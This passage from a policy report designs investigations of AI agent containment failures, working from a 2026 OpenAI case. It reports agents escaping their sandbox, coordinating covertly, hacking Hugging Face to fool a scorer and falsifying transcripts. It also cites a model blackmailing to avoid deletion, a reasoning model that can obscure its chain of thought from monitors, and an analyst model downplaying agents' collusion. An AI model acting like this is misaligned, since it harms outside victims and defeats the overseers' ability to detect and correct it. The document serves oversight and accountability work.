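The first stage should open when anyone claims that an agent got past its limits or acted on an outside system without consent. The claim should include at least one detail that the investigator could check against the lab's records, such as a time, a network address or a distinctive piece of text. An assertion that a lab's models are out of control would not qualify without such a detail. The investigator would not have to think the claim was probably true before opening this stage.

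Opening this stage would create a legal duty to preserve evidence unchanged. The duty would cover transcripts (including any chain of thought), network logs, security alerts, relevant staff messages and the weights of the models involved. The lab should also have to preserve this material without being asked, as soon as its staff or monitoring tools find a likely containment failure. OpenAI saved its package service's storage before a rebuild wiped the agents' message board, but an investigator should not have to depend on a lab choosing to do so.

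The investigator would then have 30 days to determine only whether the event happened. It could require the lab to search its records for the details in the claim, and it could watch the search and take the lab's sworn answer. Thirty days is realistic because METR and Redwood went from an agreement to a published report on a much larger question in four weeks. If the investigator found nothing, the preservation duty would end.

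Separating the duty to preserve evidence from the duty to disclose it also limits how much lawsuits can harm an investigation. Transocean resisted the CSB's subpoenas for nearly three years. A lab could still challenge a demand to hand over its transcripts, but it would have to keep them intact while the court decided. The lab would also have a weaker case against the duty to preserve, since keeping a file reveals no secrets.

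A full investigation should need more. The investigator should have good reason to believe the event happened, and at least one of these should also be true:

- An agent affected a person or system outside the lab without consent.
- Serious harm was likely, and only luck prevented it.
- The lab already knew of a similar event and had let the activity continue.

The investigator should be able to make one exception and open a full investigation when the lab has lost, altered or withheld the records needed to settle whether the event happened. Otherwise a lab could avoid a full investigation by failing to provide reliable records at the first stage. The CSB's experience suggests that there will be more cases than staff can investigate, so the investigator should also be free to decline a case that meets the threshold, provided it publishes its reasons.

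Labs could fairly object that rivals or activists would flood the first stage with claims. Requiring a checkable detail would remove many of them, and penalizing knowingly false ones would deter some others. The lab would still have to use storage and staff time on each remaining claim, and some preserved logs would contain customers' private data. These drawbacks are smaller than those of a full investigation, and much smaller than the harm of losing the only evidence of a serious incident.

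### The rule applied to OpenAI

Under this rule, the preservation duty would have begun in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed an agent with forbidden internet access. A short inquiry would probably have found the message board, and might well have ended there because nobody yet knew of any outside victim. The takeover of the package service on 26 June would have been a second event of the same kind, and OpenAI's decision to let the run continue would have met the threshold for a full investigation two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

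This version is optimistic because OpenAI says the leaders of its July security response did not know about the message board. A company that did not inform its own security leaders might not have informed an investigator either. An employee could have told the investigator, but perhaps nobody would have.

Without a report from inside OpenAI, the case would have opened on 16 July with Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so the investigator would have sent the technical details to every lab that could have run them and ordered those labs to preserve and search their records. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents by itself on 20 July, so the order might have saved only a few days. The wider scope would have mattered more, because the full investigation could have examined the boards from May, the decision of 27 June and the restart in July, all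 of which METR's agreement excluded. When researchers found the German wiki in September, the investigator could have checked it against transcripts already covered by the preservation duty.

### A claim the lab denies

In an invented case, the owner of a small online archive finds several thousand strange edits from three nights in March. The accounts that made them swap hints about a programming test, and some name a model from a lab called Northfield. Northfield says its agents never touched the site and suggests that a prankster or a customer made the edits.

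None of the federal bills would guarantee the archive's owner an investigation. Northfield does not believe anything reportable happened, so it files nothing. The owner could complain to the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, but an official might not read the complaint.

Under the two-stage rule, the owner can open the first stage by supplying the times, network addresses and text of the edits. Northfield must then preserve its records for those nights and the surrounding weeks, and search them for the text while an investigator watches. Because agents can falsify their own transcripts, as OpenAI's agents did, the investigator also compares the results with network records that the agents could not have changed.

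If the text is in one of Northfield's own test runs, the denial was wrong, and the investigator opens a full investigation because the archive never agreed to take part. If the text is in a customer's account, Northfield was right that its tests were not to blame. The investigator then closes the case, and also passes the evidence to the police if the edits look criminal. If there is no match and the records are complete, the investigator publishes that finding, which gives Northfield a much better answer to the accusation than its own denial.

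The hardest case is a search that finds no match but shows that the second night's logs are missing. That gap would be enough to open a full investigation, starting with what happened to the logs. It would not prove that Northfield's agents edited the archive, because an ordinary storage fault might have caused it.

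## How could investigators secure and read the logs?

In the Northfield example, the investigator could settle the complaint only with records that Northfield itself had kept. A legal duty to preserve such records is of little use unless investigators know which ones to demand and can tell whether anyone has changed them. Investigators also have to read the records, and one person reading the transcripts in the OpenAI case full time might have needed more than 160 years.

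### Which records to demand

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what information would test each one. They sort causes into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent understood its situation or chose what to do.

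The attack on Hugging Face had causes of all three kinds. OpenAI's training had rewarded some agents for cheating, which was a system factor. The impossible tasks and the leaky package service were part of the context. The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had got their answers, which was a cognitive error. An investigator would need the training history to test the system factor, the test configuration to test the contextual factors, and the transcripts to test the cognitive error.

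| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | What an agent did, and the reasoning it wrote down | Whether that reasoning was the real cause |
| Network and access logs | Which machine reached which system, when, and with whose credentials | Why, and sometimes which agent |
| Test configuration | What the agent could reach, and what the testers told it | Whether staff knew about a gap |
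| Model version | Which weights ran, and with which safeguards | How training produced the behaviour |
| Change history | Who altered the model, its instructions or the test, and when | Whether the change caused the incident |
| Monitoring alerts | What the lab's tools flagged, and when | Whether anyone understood the alert |
| Staff messages | What people knew and decided | Anything they said aloud |

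Investigators can easily overlook the history of changes to a model. In April 2025, an update caused OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter its users. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI itself had trouble finding the cause, because several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to produce the problem. An outsider would struggle to test that explanation without a dated list of the changes.

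In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) list the traces an AI system leaves at each stage of its life, from data gathering to everyday use, and assess whether existing forensic methods can analyse each one. They think those methods can establish what an AI system did. There is not yet a reliable forensic method for showing why a model did it, or how a given training choice affected the model. They therefore advise investigators to start with policies, audits, test results and version histories, and often to examine the model itself last.

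They tested their list on the NTSB's file on a 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The public docket has 44 items, which mention 30 pieces of evidence about the AI system. Twenty-six are policies, technical documentation, audits and similar records, including the rules on drivers' phones and seat belts. The other four record what the car sensed and predicted. None of the 30 is the trained model, but the NTSB could still explain the parts Uber and its safety driver played.

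This is only one case, which Staeves and colleagues chose because it touched several stages, and it involved one car rather than 700 agents. Written records can also be wrong, as PG&E's pipe records were. For the test configuration in particular, investigators need both the document describing the settings and the settings that were running.

Records sometimes lack times for individual actions. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied gave only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues had to look for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, then estimate the times in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. If the transcripts had included exact times, the researchers could have spent that effort studying what the agents did.

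### Proving that nobody changed the records

The simplest protection is for the investigator or an outside custodian to hold an independent copy of the logs from the first day of the case. But this can't show whether someone edited the original before the copy was made. To detect earlier edits, labs would have to protect their logs continuously, before anyone knows there will be an incident.

A hash function, written H, turns any file into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

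h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i, and h(i−1) is the fingerprint of the previous entry. Suppose a log has 10,000 entries, and somebody later alters entry 4,000. Its fingerprint changes, so the next one changes too, and so on to the end of the log.

The chain alone is not enough, because a person who controls the whole log can recalculate the last 6,001 fingerprints in a moment so that the chain is consistent again. The lab therefore has to give its newest fingerprint to someone outside, perhaps every hour. The recalculated fingerprint for the end of the night would then not match the one the outsider holds. Anyone who wanted to change an entry undetected would have to do it within the hour, before the lab sent the next fingerprint.

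Storing fingerprints of the logs elsewhere costs very little, and a lab could not plausibly object that it exposes secrets, since nobody can reconstruct a log from its fingerprints. It would have removed one of the doubts about the OpenAI inquiry. OpenAI copied the agents' message board only on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to edit it. If hourly fingerprints had been stored elsewhere, METR and Redwood could have checked whether the messages from the week of the attack had been changed since.

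A fingerprint shows that a log has changed but not what it originally contained, so investigators also need the copy. A hash chain also cannot expose an entry that was false when it was written, or an event that nobody logged. Some of OpenAI's agents altered parts of their own records, but their changes to log files in their sandboxes did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately.

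Labs should make it a rule to record agents' actions with a system that runs outside the sandbox. Investigators should compare at least two records of any important event, chosen so that no single agent or employee could have changed them all. Some of these records will be held outside the lab. Staeves and colleagues point out that AI systems often run on rented machines, and that the companies renting them out usually keep usage and billing records. The victim may also have records, as Hugging Face did.

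When records are missing, investigators can look for traces of the deletion. Staeves and colleagues leave deliberate destruction of evidence for future research, but they mention deletion logs, backup expiry records and certificates of destruction. In the Northfield case, investigators would ask for these first to trace the missing logs from the second night.

### Reading 6.5 billion tokens

OpenAI redacted the exact length of its transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues say that most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, the 1,300 transcripts held 6.5 billion tokens. A person reading 330 tokens (roughly 250 words) a minute would need about 330,000 hours to read them. Semafor's lower estimate, about 10,000 typical novels, would still take one reader about 67,000 hours at 100,000 words a novel.

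A model can process text much faster. On the researchers' first visit, OpenAI limited them to 40 million tokens a minute, so one pass over all 6.5 billion would have taken almost three hours. On the third visit the limit was 400 million, which cut the time to about 16 minutes. The researchers eventually made 12 passes over the full set, each to look for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. A lab could slow an investigation by keeping the limit low, even if it handed over every file.

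The lab can also obstruct an investigation by accident. GPT-5.6 Sol has safeguards against helping hackers, which at first interfered with the researchers' work because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI then gave the researchers access without those safeguards. An investigator should be entitled to such access from the start.

The analysis was unreliable. While preparing an early chart, one AI analyst missed a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real.

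Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One AI analyst played down the malicious request to change Hugging Face's code. A second then reviewed the episode and suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the request. This kind of error is worse than a random one because it biases every summary in the same direction.

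The researchers could not check everything by hand because the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. They had little time for the results of three of the 12 passes, including the final search for agents evading security checks. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they also say that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI, and the arithmetic supports this claim.

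Sol's role in the attack makes the problem harder. The researchers worried that reading so many examples of agents colluding might make Sol more likely to protect them. It could have done so by leaving things out, without lying.

A public investigator could reduce this risk by using at least two models from different developers and comparing their answers. Labs would object to sending transcripts to a rival, so the investigator should run the second model on its own computers. It should also include some transcripts with misconduct it already knows about, to measure how much each model misses. Both models may still miss the same misconduct, so people have to read some of the evidence. Reading even one transcript of 5 million tokens would take a person about 250 hours, so reviewers would have to read randomly chosen passages.

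### Testing whether the set is complete

Investigators also need to know whether the lab has given them everything relevant. They can learn a lot about this from a small random sample if they have a second record of the same events. METR and Redwood took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to trace them to the transcripts.

Suppose the transcripts cover a share p of all the messages. The chance of successfully tracing 100 random messages is then p^100. To find the lowest coverage that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set that chance to 5%:

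p^100 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.97

If the true coverage were below 97%, a perfect result from a sample of 100 messages would occur less than one time in 20, so 97% is the one-sided 95% lower bound on coverage. The bound depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the archive size, so 100 messages are as informative about an archive of a million as about one of 70,000. A perfect result from 300 messages raises the bound to 99%.

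Wijk and colleagues matched 93 of the 100 messages exactly and traced another six only as far as an agent or its automated script. Counting all 99, the same method gives a lower bound of about 95%. Their figure of "well over 95%" is therefore a fair best estimate, but the sample alone does not rule out a share close to 95%.

An agent's transcript can be incomplete. Some transcripts ended too early, and sometimes an agent's virtual computer reset to an earlier state and wiped the recent record. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending messages it had sent. The researchers estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The lower bound is about 87%, counting only the 93 exact matches.

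A small sample can reveal a large gap in the records. In early August, the researchers warned that they had records of only a minority of the attack, because they had found 15 messages about it but could find who wrote only three of them.

However, a sample from the board would miss agents that never posted there. Some passed files to each other through outside services, although the researchers think this was a small minority of the communication. A public investigator could partly fill that gap by drawing a second sample from the victim's records. It could pick 100 of the attack events that Hugging Face recorded and try to match each to an OpenAI transcript. This would test how much of the break-in the transcripts cover, using a list that OpenAI had no part in compiling.

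### When models' reasoning becomes harder to read

All this assumes that the transcripts contain useful information. The chain of thought is especially valuable because labs mostly avoid rewarding or punishing what a model writes there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explained that it may therefore include things a model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. An investigator could have established from network logs alone that agents broke into Hugging Face, but why they did it became clear only from their reasoning.

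OpenAI had earlier found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, eight days after the two reports on the attack, was harder to monitor. OpenAI measures this by having a second model read a model's reasoning and answer a question about that model's behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its reasoning was shorter and often left out the relevant evidence. Astra was more likely than Sol to write almost no reasoning.

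Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. An investigator could not learn from that transcript how Astra reached the answer.

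Just before the release, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were worried about recurrent depth, a design that lets Astra do part of its reasoning without writing it down. They warned that people might lose the ability to monitor agents' reasoning sooner as a result. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline that OpenAI had measured to models becoming more capable, not to changes in architecture. A lab could change a design that caused the decline. Korbak's explanation is more worrying for investigators, because other labs' models would probably show the same decline as they became more capable. In September, Blumenthal asked OpenAI what it had done to find out how the design would affect its records of agents' actions and reasoning.

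*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". But OpenAI gives several reasons for releasing the model anyway. Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When a specialised monitor could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, almost no sabotage got past it. Astra also behaved better overall than Sol, receiving 34 flags for serious misbehaviour against Sol's 73 in simulations of 54,218 coding tasks.

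Those arguments are reasonable when deciding whether to release a model, but they are less useful to an investigator. The short and empty reasoning appeared in tests where nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A lower rate of misbehaviour also does little to help an investigator explain an incident that has already happened. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit, though Gizmodo noted that the company did not define that limit.

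Investigators would still have the logs of what agents did, so they could usually work out the sequence of events. Motive would be much harder to establish, and they would have to rely more on experiments with the model. They would also have to be careful about what they infer when a transcript contains no sign of deception. This is modest evidence that there was none if the transcript is from Sol, but weaker evidence if it is from Astra. Labs should therefore have to hand over the readability results for the exact model version along with its transcripts.

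## How could investigators examine the model and its weights?

If models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will have to learn more from experiments. Logs record what happened once, but they cannot show whether the same model would do it again, under what conditions, or what in its training produced the behaviour. METR and Redwood could not run such experiments on the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

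An action on its own is also weak evidence of motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and used blackmail in 86% of runs. Researchers then removed an instruction telling the model to analyse what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, and the rate fell to 18%. They could not have found this effect by rereading the original transcripts.

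The remedy depends on why the model acted. If a model deletes monitoring code because it is confused, a filter that waits for a person's approval may be enough, but a model that meant to disable its overseers would probably find a way around the filter.

### What each level of access can answer

| What investigators can do | What they can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Read outputs | What the model did this time | How often it would do it |
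| Send prompts | How it responds to new situations | Whether the lab has changed it since the incident |
| Run the exact version with its original tools | How often the behaviour returns, and which conditions matter | What in training produced it |
| Inspect internal activity | Signs of how the model had read its situation | Whether those signs explain the action |
| See the training data | Whether training included or rewarded similar behaviour | Whether those examples made the difference |
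| Retrain a copy with some examples removed | Whether those examples made the difference | Whether the original training had other causes too |

Internal activity means the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. They disappear from the chips' memory almost at once, but investigators who have the exact weights and the full text the agent saw can run that text through the model again and get nearly the same numbers. They could test Anthropic's claim that Claude thought it was in a simulation by finding a pattern in the activity that separates known simulations from known real targets, then checking which of the two the activity during the break-ins resembled.

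Retraining is the most direct way to test whether something in training caused a behavior. OpenAI's research model would be a good subject because OpenAI trained it while agents had the unplanned message board and internet access. Investigators could take a copy saved before that period, if one exists, and continue its training twice, once with the episodes involving the board and once without. If only the copy trained with those episodes looked for other agents, the board would be a likely cause. If both copies did, the cause might be OpenAI's deliberate training for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

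Such an experiment depends on an accurate record of the model's training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer fingerprints the weights at regular intervals, and an auditor repeats the training to check whether it produces the same fingerprints. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which would normally change the fingerprints, so the trainer also logs its rounding choices for the auditor to copy. Repeating a frontier model's whole training would be extremely expensive, so investigators would more realistically repeat a short stretch of it.

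### One incident from three positions

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that access determines what an investigator can conclude. It illustrates this with an invented case in which a financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

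The model's supplier has "white-box" access to the weights and training data. It traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the data used to adapt the model, and reports this with high confidence. The financial firm has "grey-box" access to logs, instructions and stored documents, but not to the model's internals. It can show that a suspicious document in its database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. An outside regulator has "black-box" access, so it sees only outputs and whatever the others hand over. It can show a harmful pattern but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. It then learns that the supplier has already updated the model, and reports its conclusion with low confidence.

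Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose the facts of this case, and they describe their method as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a set of real investigations. But the pattern fits the summer of 2026 well, when Hugging Face had excellent records of its own servers but could not tell whose model had attacked them.

The confidence grades don't cover whether readers should trust the person reporting. The supplier has the best evidence but also the most to lose, so in a dispute readers can rely on its high-confidence findings only if it is honest. The regulator is in the weakest position, but the technology doesn't require this. A law could give a public investigator the same access as the supplier.

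*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of labs. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would affect their conclusions. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs, and judged in January 2026 that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

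An investigator of a disputed incident can't take the lab's word, but has a smaller job than a level 4 auditor, who would have to vouch for a whole company. The investigator only has to establish that one set of weights is the right one and that nobody interfered with a particular series of tests. That seems achievable now, provided the investigator controls where and how the tests run.

### Where to run the tests

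Investigators could work on the lab's premises, as METR and Redwood did. The weights stay in the building, so the visit adds little risk of theft, and the lab already has the necessary computers. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of the team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. However, working on site limits the investigators' independence, because the lab can ration their computing time and read every prompt they type, which could reveal what they suspect. If they reach the model through the lab's ordinary interface, they see only its name and can't tell which version they are testing.

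A sealed facility run by the investigator, with no connection to the outside, would be much more independent. Investigators would load the weights themselves and test them in private, so it would be harder for a lab to hide that it had substituted a different model. But moving the weights there creates another copy that could be stolen. After a few cases, the facility might hold models from several rival labs, which would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. It would also cost the most. An agency with the CSB's budget of $14 million a year could hardly afford to keep enough hardware for frontier models idle between cases. The facility would also need each lab's own software to run that lab's models.

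Having lab staff run the tests while investigators watch costs the public the least. The mill's contractors in Longview are taking the burst tank apart under a similar arrangement. The risk of theft barely changes because the investigators never handle the weights. However, they cannot tell from a screen which weights a command has loaded, as they could see a contractor cut the wrong piece of steel. Without a separate check, this arrangement gives a lab the best opportunity to supply a different model.

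In most cases the best choice is probably a mixture, in which the investigator runs a disconnected group of machines inside the lab's building. The lab guards the doors, while the investigator installs the software, chooses the tests and keeps the results. The NTSB has similar authority over tests on a broken pipe. Observed tests would be enough for simple questions, such as how a model answers a fixed set of prompts. A separate facility would be worth the cost and the extra risk of theft if investigators could not trust the lab's building, for example because AI agents had taken control of systems there.

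### Proving that it is the right model

*Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) lists model authentication among the field's tasks. Weights can be authenticated in the same way as logs. When the preservation duty begins, the lab computes a fingerprint of the weights and gives it to the investigator. Before each test, the investigator's own software fingerprints the weights again. If the two fingerprints differ, the file being tested is not the one the lab preserved.

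The check is quick even for a very large model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and a computer that reads a gigabyte a second would fingerprint them in about 33 minutes. The lab has to freeze the version its agents actually used, because a compressed copy of the same model would have a different fingerprint.

As with logs, a lab can publish a fingerprint of its model without revealing the model. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for checking AI services, the provider publishes the fingerprint when the service starts and keeps the weights private. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a version that includes a random number in the calculation, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the model. In the certification procedure that paper describes, however, the provider sees the audit data before committing to a model. An investigator should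 take the fingerprint before revealing any tests, because a lab that saw the tests first could prepare a version of the model that passes them.

A fingerprint of the model file taken on the first day of a case shows that the file has not changed since then, but not that the agents ran on it. A lab could freeze the wrong version by mistake or on purpose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", a timestamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model, settings and information that produced it. Labs could create this record with little effort by taking a model's fingerprint whenever they load it for a run and sending that fingerprint to an outside custodian with the log fingerprints.

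A second check compares the model with the transcripts. A model scores possible next tokens before it picks one, and in *IMMACULATE* the provider records scores as the model runs and immediately commits to them. An investigator with the weights could later run part of a transcript through the model and check whether it produces similar scores. The scores would match only approximately if the investigator used different chips from the provider's. Storing the scores takes about a kilobyte per token, so the estimated 6.5 billion tokens in the OpenAI transcripts would need about 6.5 terabytes.

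*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a related technique that could benefit observed tests the most. The lab attaches a mathematical proof that a result came from the fingerprinted weights. The investigator can check this proof without seeing the weights, although the proof reveals the model's architecture. The technique works for calculations that the investigator can specify exactly, but it is a poor substitute for access at the start of a case, when the investigator chooses each question based on the previous answer.

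### Rerunning the incident

With the right model in place, investigators can recreate the incident and count how often the behaviour returns. Suppose the model shows it in a share p of runs. A single run misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, set that to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

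A behaviour that appears in 1% of runs takes 299 runs. One that appears in 0.1% takes 2,995.

Even rarer behaviour can matter because labs run so many agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and one of them set up the main message board. Investigators would need about 60,000 runs to catch something that one agent in 20,000 does.

Repeating long runs takes a lot of compute. At 5 million tokens each, 2,995 runs would produce about 15 billion tokens, more than twice the estimated length of the original transcripts. Investigators can avoid most of this computation by restoring the agent's files and transcript to the moment before a decision, then rerunning only the next few steps. This measures only how often an agent that has already reached that point goes ahead.

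The formula also holds only if the runs do not affect each other, but OpenAI's agents recruited one another. A rerun with 1,200 agents on a shared board would therefore count as one trial, not 1,200. Investigators could probably run only a few trials of that size. They could still test parts of the account thousands of times, such as whether an agent accepts an assignment from a stranger.

Investigators learn most from reruns when they change one condition and keep the rest the same. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot. The researchers gave the model a small coding job that required fixing many older errors, and in 13% of runs it broke its instructions to avoid the work. It broke them less often when the researchers reduced the number of errors. When they asked it what someone else should do in the same position,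 it never recommended leaving the errors alone. The researchers concluded that the model had understood the job and was in effect lazy.

They then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, to test whether it would hide what it had done. It chose the narrower review no more often after cheating than after doing the job properly. They did not treat this as proof of innocence, because the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

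Investigators could rerun the attack on Hugging Face in the same way. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so in one group of reruns investigators would tell them, truthfully, that the scorer checked only the final answer. If the attacks stopped, that would strongly support the finding that the agents had mainly wanted to fool the scorer. In a second group, the agents would receive only solvable tasks. In a third, they would be offered a more harmful shortcut, to test whether they would have gone further, a question that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded.

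### When the behaviour does not come back

An incident may have happened even if a rerun fails to reproduce it, so a lab would be wrong to cite the failed rerun as evidence that it never did. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of runs, a test of 299 runs will miss it about 74% of the time. Clean results in all 299 runs would support only the conclusion that the behaviour's rate is below about 1% under the test conditions.

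Those conditions may differ from the original ones. After the attack, Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and the maker of OpenAI's package service worked on fixes for the flaws that agents had used. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that a faithful rerun needs at least the transcript and a saved copy of the agent's files, and that even these may not be enough if the agent used live websites. Another model could simulate the websites' replies, but the agent might behave differently if it noticed something artificial about them.

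A successful rerun shows that the model can behave a certain way, but it does not prove that the event took place. It would be useful in the Northfield case, but investigators would need logs to establish who edited the archive. A rerun is better for explaining an incident that the records have already confirmed.

Reruns also need stronger isolation than the original test, because investigators would be recreating the conditions of a containment failure with a model that has already caused one. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, an agent gained full control of the machine hosting its sandbox. Ten days later, agents running a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. If an investigator restored a copy of OpenAI's systems without removing that key material, the next agent could use it too.

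The machines should therefore start clean and have no physical connection to any outside network. Investigators would replace real credentials with dummies and outside services with imitations, so that an attack could succeed without reaching anyone. They should also set a time limit in advance, and someone with no stake in finishing the experiment should be able to cut the power.

### The model that OpenAI locked away

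OpenAI reported that it had locked down the research model's weights by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers. The next day it shut down another, little-used version from the same family. It also moved the family's saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

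These steps were sensible for a company trying to prevent a second attack, but they left outsiders with no way to test OpenAI's explanation of the first.

A body with legal powers could start with steps that don't require running the model. It could order OpenAI to delete nothing and to list every saved version of the model and every model derived from it. It could also demand a digital fingerprint of each, along with the settings and software needed to run them. An outside custodian could hold an encrypted copy while OpenAI kept the key, so a thief would need to steal both.

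A stronger power would let investigators run the model. The NTSB can already demand enough design data to simulate an accident, and the equivalent for AI would be an order to restore access to the model for specified experiments over a fixed period.

OpenAI would have a serious case for refusing investigators access. The model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running it had already broken into another company with no human directing them. Anyone who stole the weights could run it without OpenAI's safeguards. Each decrypted copy and each person with access adds to the risk of theft. An experiment could also go wrong. A new agency would have no record of keeping such models secure, whereas OpenAI could at least say that it had refused its own staff access too.

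Still, a lab could make the same argument after any serious incident, and the more dangerous the model, the less outsiders would learn about it. The cause may also matter beyond this model. Wijk and colleagues could not examine whether the model would eventually have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models. OpenAI's report sets conditions for bringing models back into use, including restricted environments, monitoring and review, so some form of controlled access seems possible.

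A fair rule would let a lab object to how an experiment is run but not veto the experiment. The investigator would first have to name a question that the logs could not answer and try to answer it with a less dangerous model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, is the obvious first choice, with its safeguards removed as they were in July. If Sol behaved the same way under the same conditions, the case for running the research model again would be weaker. If it did not, investigators would have good reason to ask what OpenAI had done differently in training the research model. If the two sides still could not agree on safe conditions, a judge with independent security advice should decide, and the weights should stay encrypted until then.

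## How could investigators question staff and obtain internal findings?

Even with every log and a working copy of the model, investigators could not tell why people at OpenAI let its hacking test continue on 27 June 2026, or why they restarted its tests on 7 July. The published accounts say little about these decisions. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. Wijk and colleagues, whose agreement did not cover management decisions, write only that "OpenAI gave approval".

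OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An investigator would want to ask the on-call staff what they learned from the alert, whether anyone had mentioned the agent that another team saw on the internet in late May, and who had the authority to stop the run. The investigator would also want to ask what consequences stopping it would have had for them, because no log would show that someone was worried about ruining a colleague's experiment.

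### Who may sit in the room

The CSB and the NTSB can subpoena witnesses. Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB), which investigates air, marine, rail and pipeline accidents, has a stronger power to compel answers and gives witnesses more protection in return.

| | CSB | NTSB | TSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | Subpoena, enforced by a court | Subpoena, enforced by a court | Written notice; refusing is a crime |
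| Who may accompany the witness | A lawyer if the witness is under subpoena; otherwise only with permission | One representative | One person |
| Company lawyers | The board can exclude a lawyer with several clients, but needs concrete evidence of obstruction | Allowed if the witness chooses one, but may not argue for the employer | Allowed if the witness chooses one, unless the lawyer is also a witness |
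| Use against the witness | No ban in the interview rules | No ban in the interview rules | Banned, except for offences such as lying to the investigator |

An engineer may not want to criticise a manager in front of a lawyer the company pays, and a lawyer who sits in on several interviews learns what each witness has said. Under the CSB's rules, in eCFR's *Administrative Investigations* (2001), the board keeps subpoenaed witnesses apart and can refuse a witness a copy of their own transcript if the copy might harm the investigation. But if the board excludes a lawyer, it must give written reasons within five working days. The witness can then appeal, which suspends the subpoena until the board decides. A company could use these appeals to delay an investigation.

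Under the simpler rules of the NTSB (2022), a witness's representative may advise the witness but may not add to the testimony, and an investigator can remove anyone disruptive. Airlines and unions had asked for two representatives, one from each side. The NTSB refused because two advisers could give conflicting advice and the interview was meant to collect facts, not to represent every interest.

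In Canada, compelled interviews take place in private. Under the Government of Canada's *Transportation Safety Board Regulations* (2018), the witness may bring a companion, but not someone the investigator has also ordered to give a statement. At a lab, this rule would stop a manager who had approved a restart from accompanying the engineer who had objected to it, if both had been ordered to give statements.

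### How Canada protects what witnesses say

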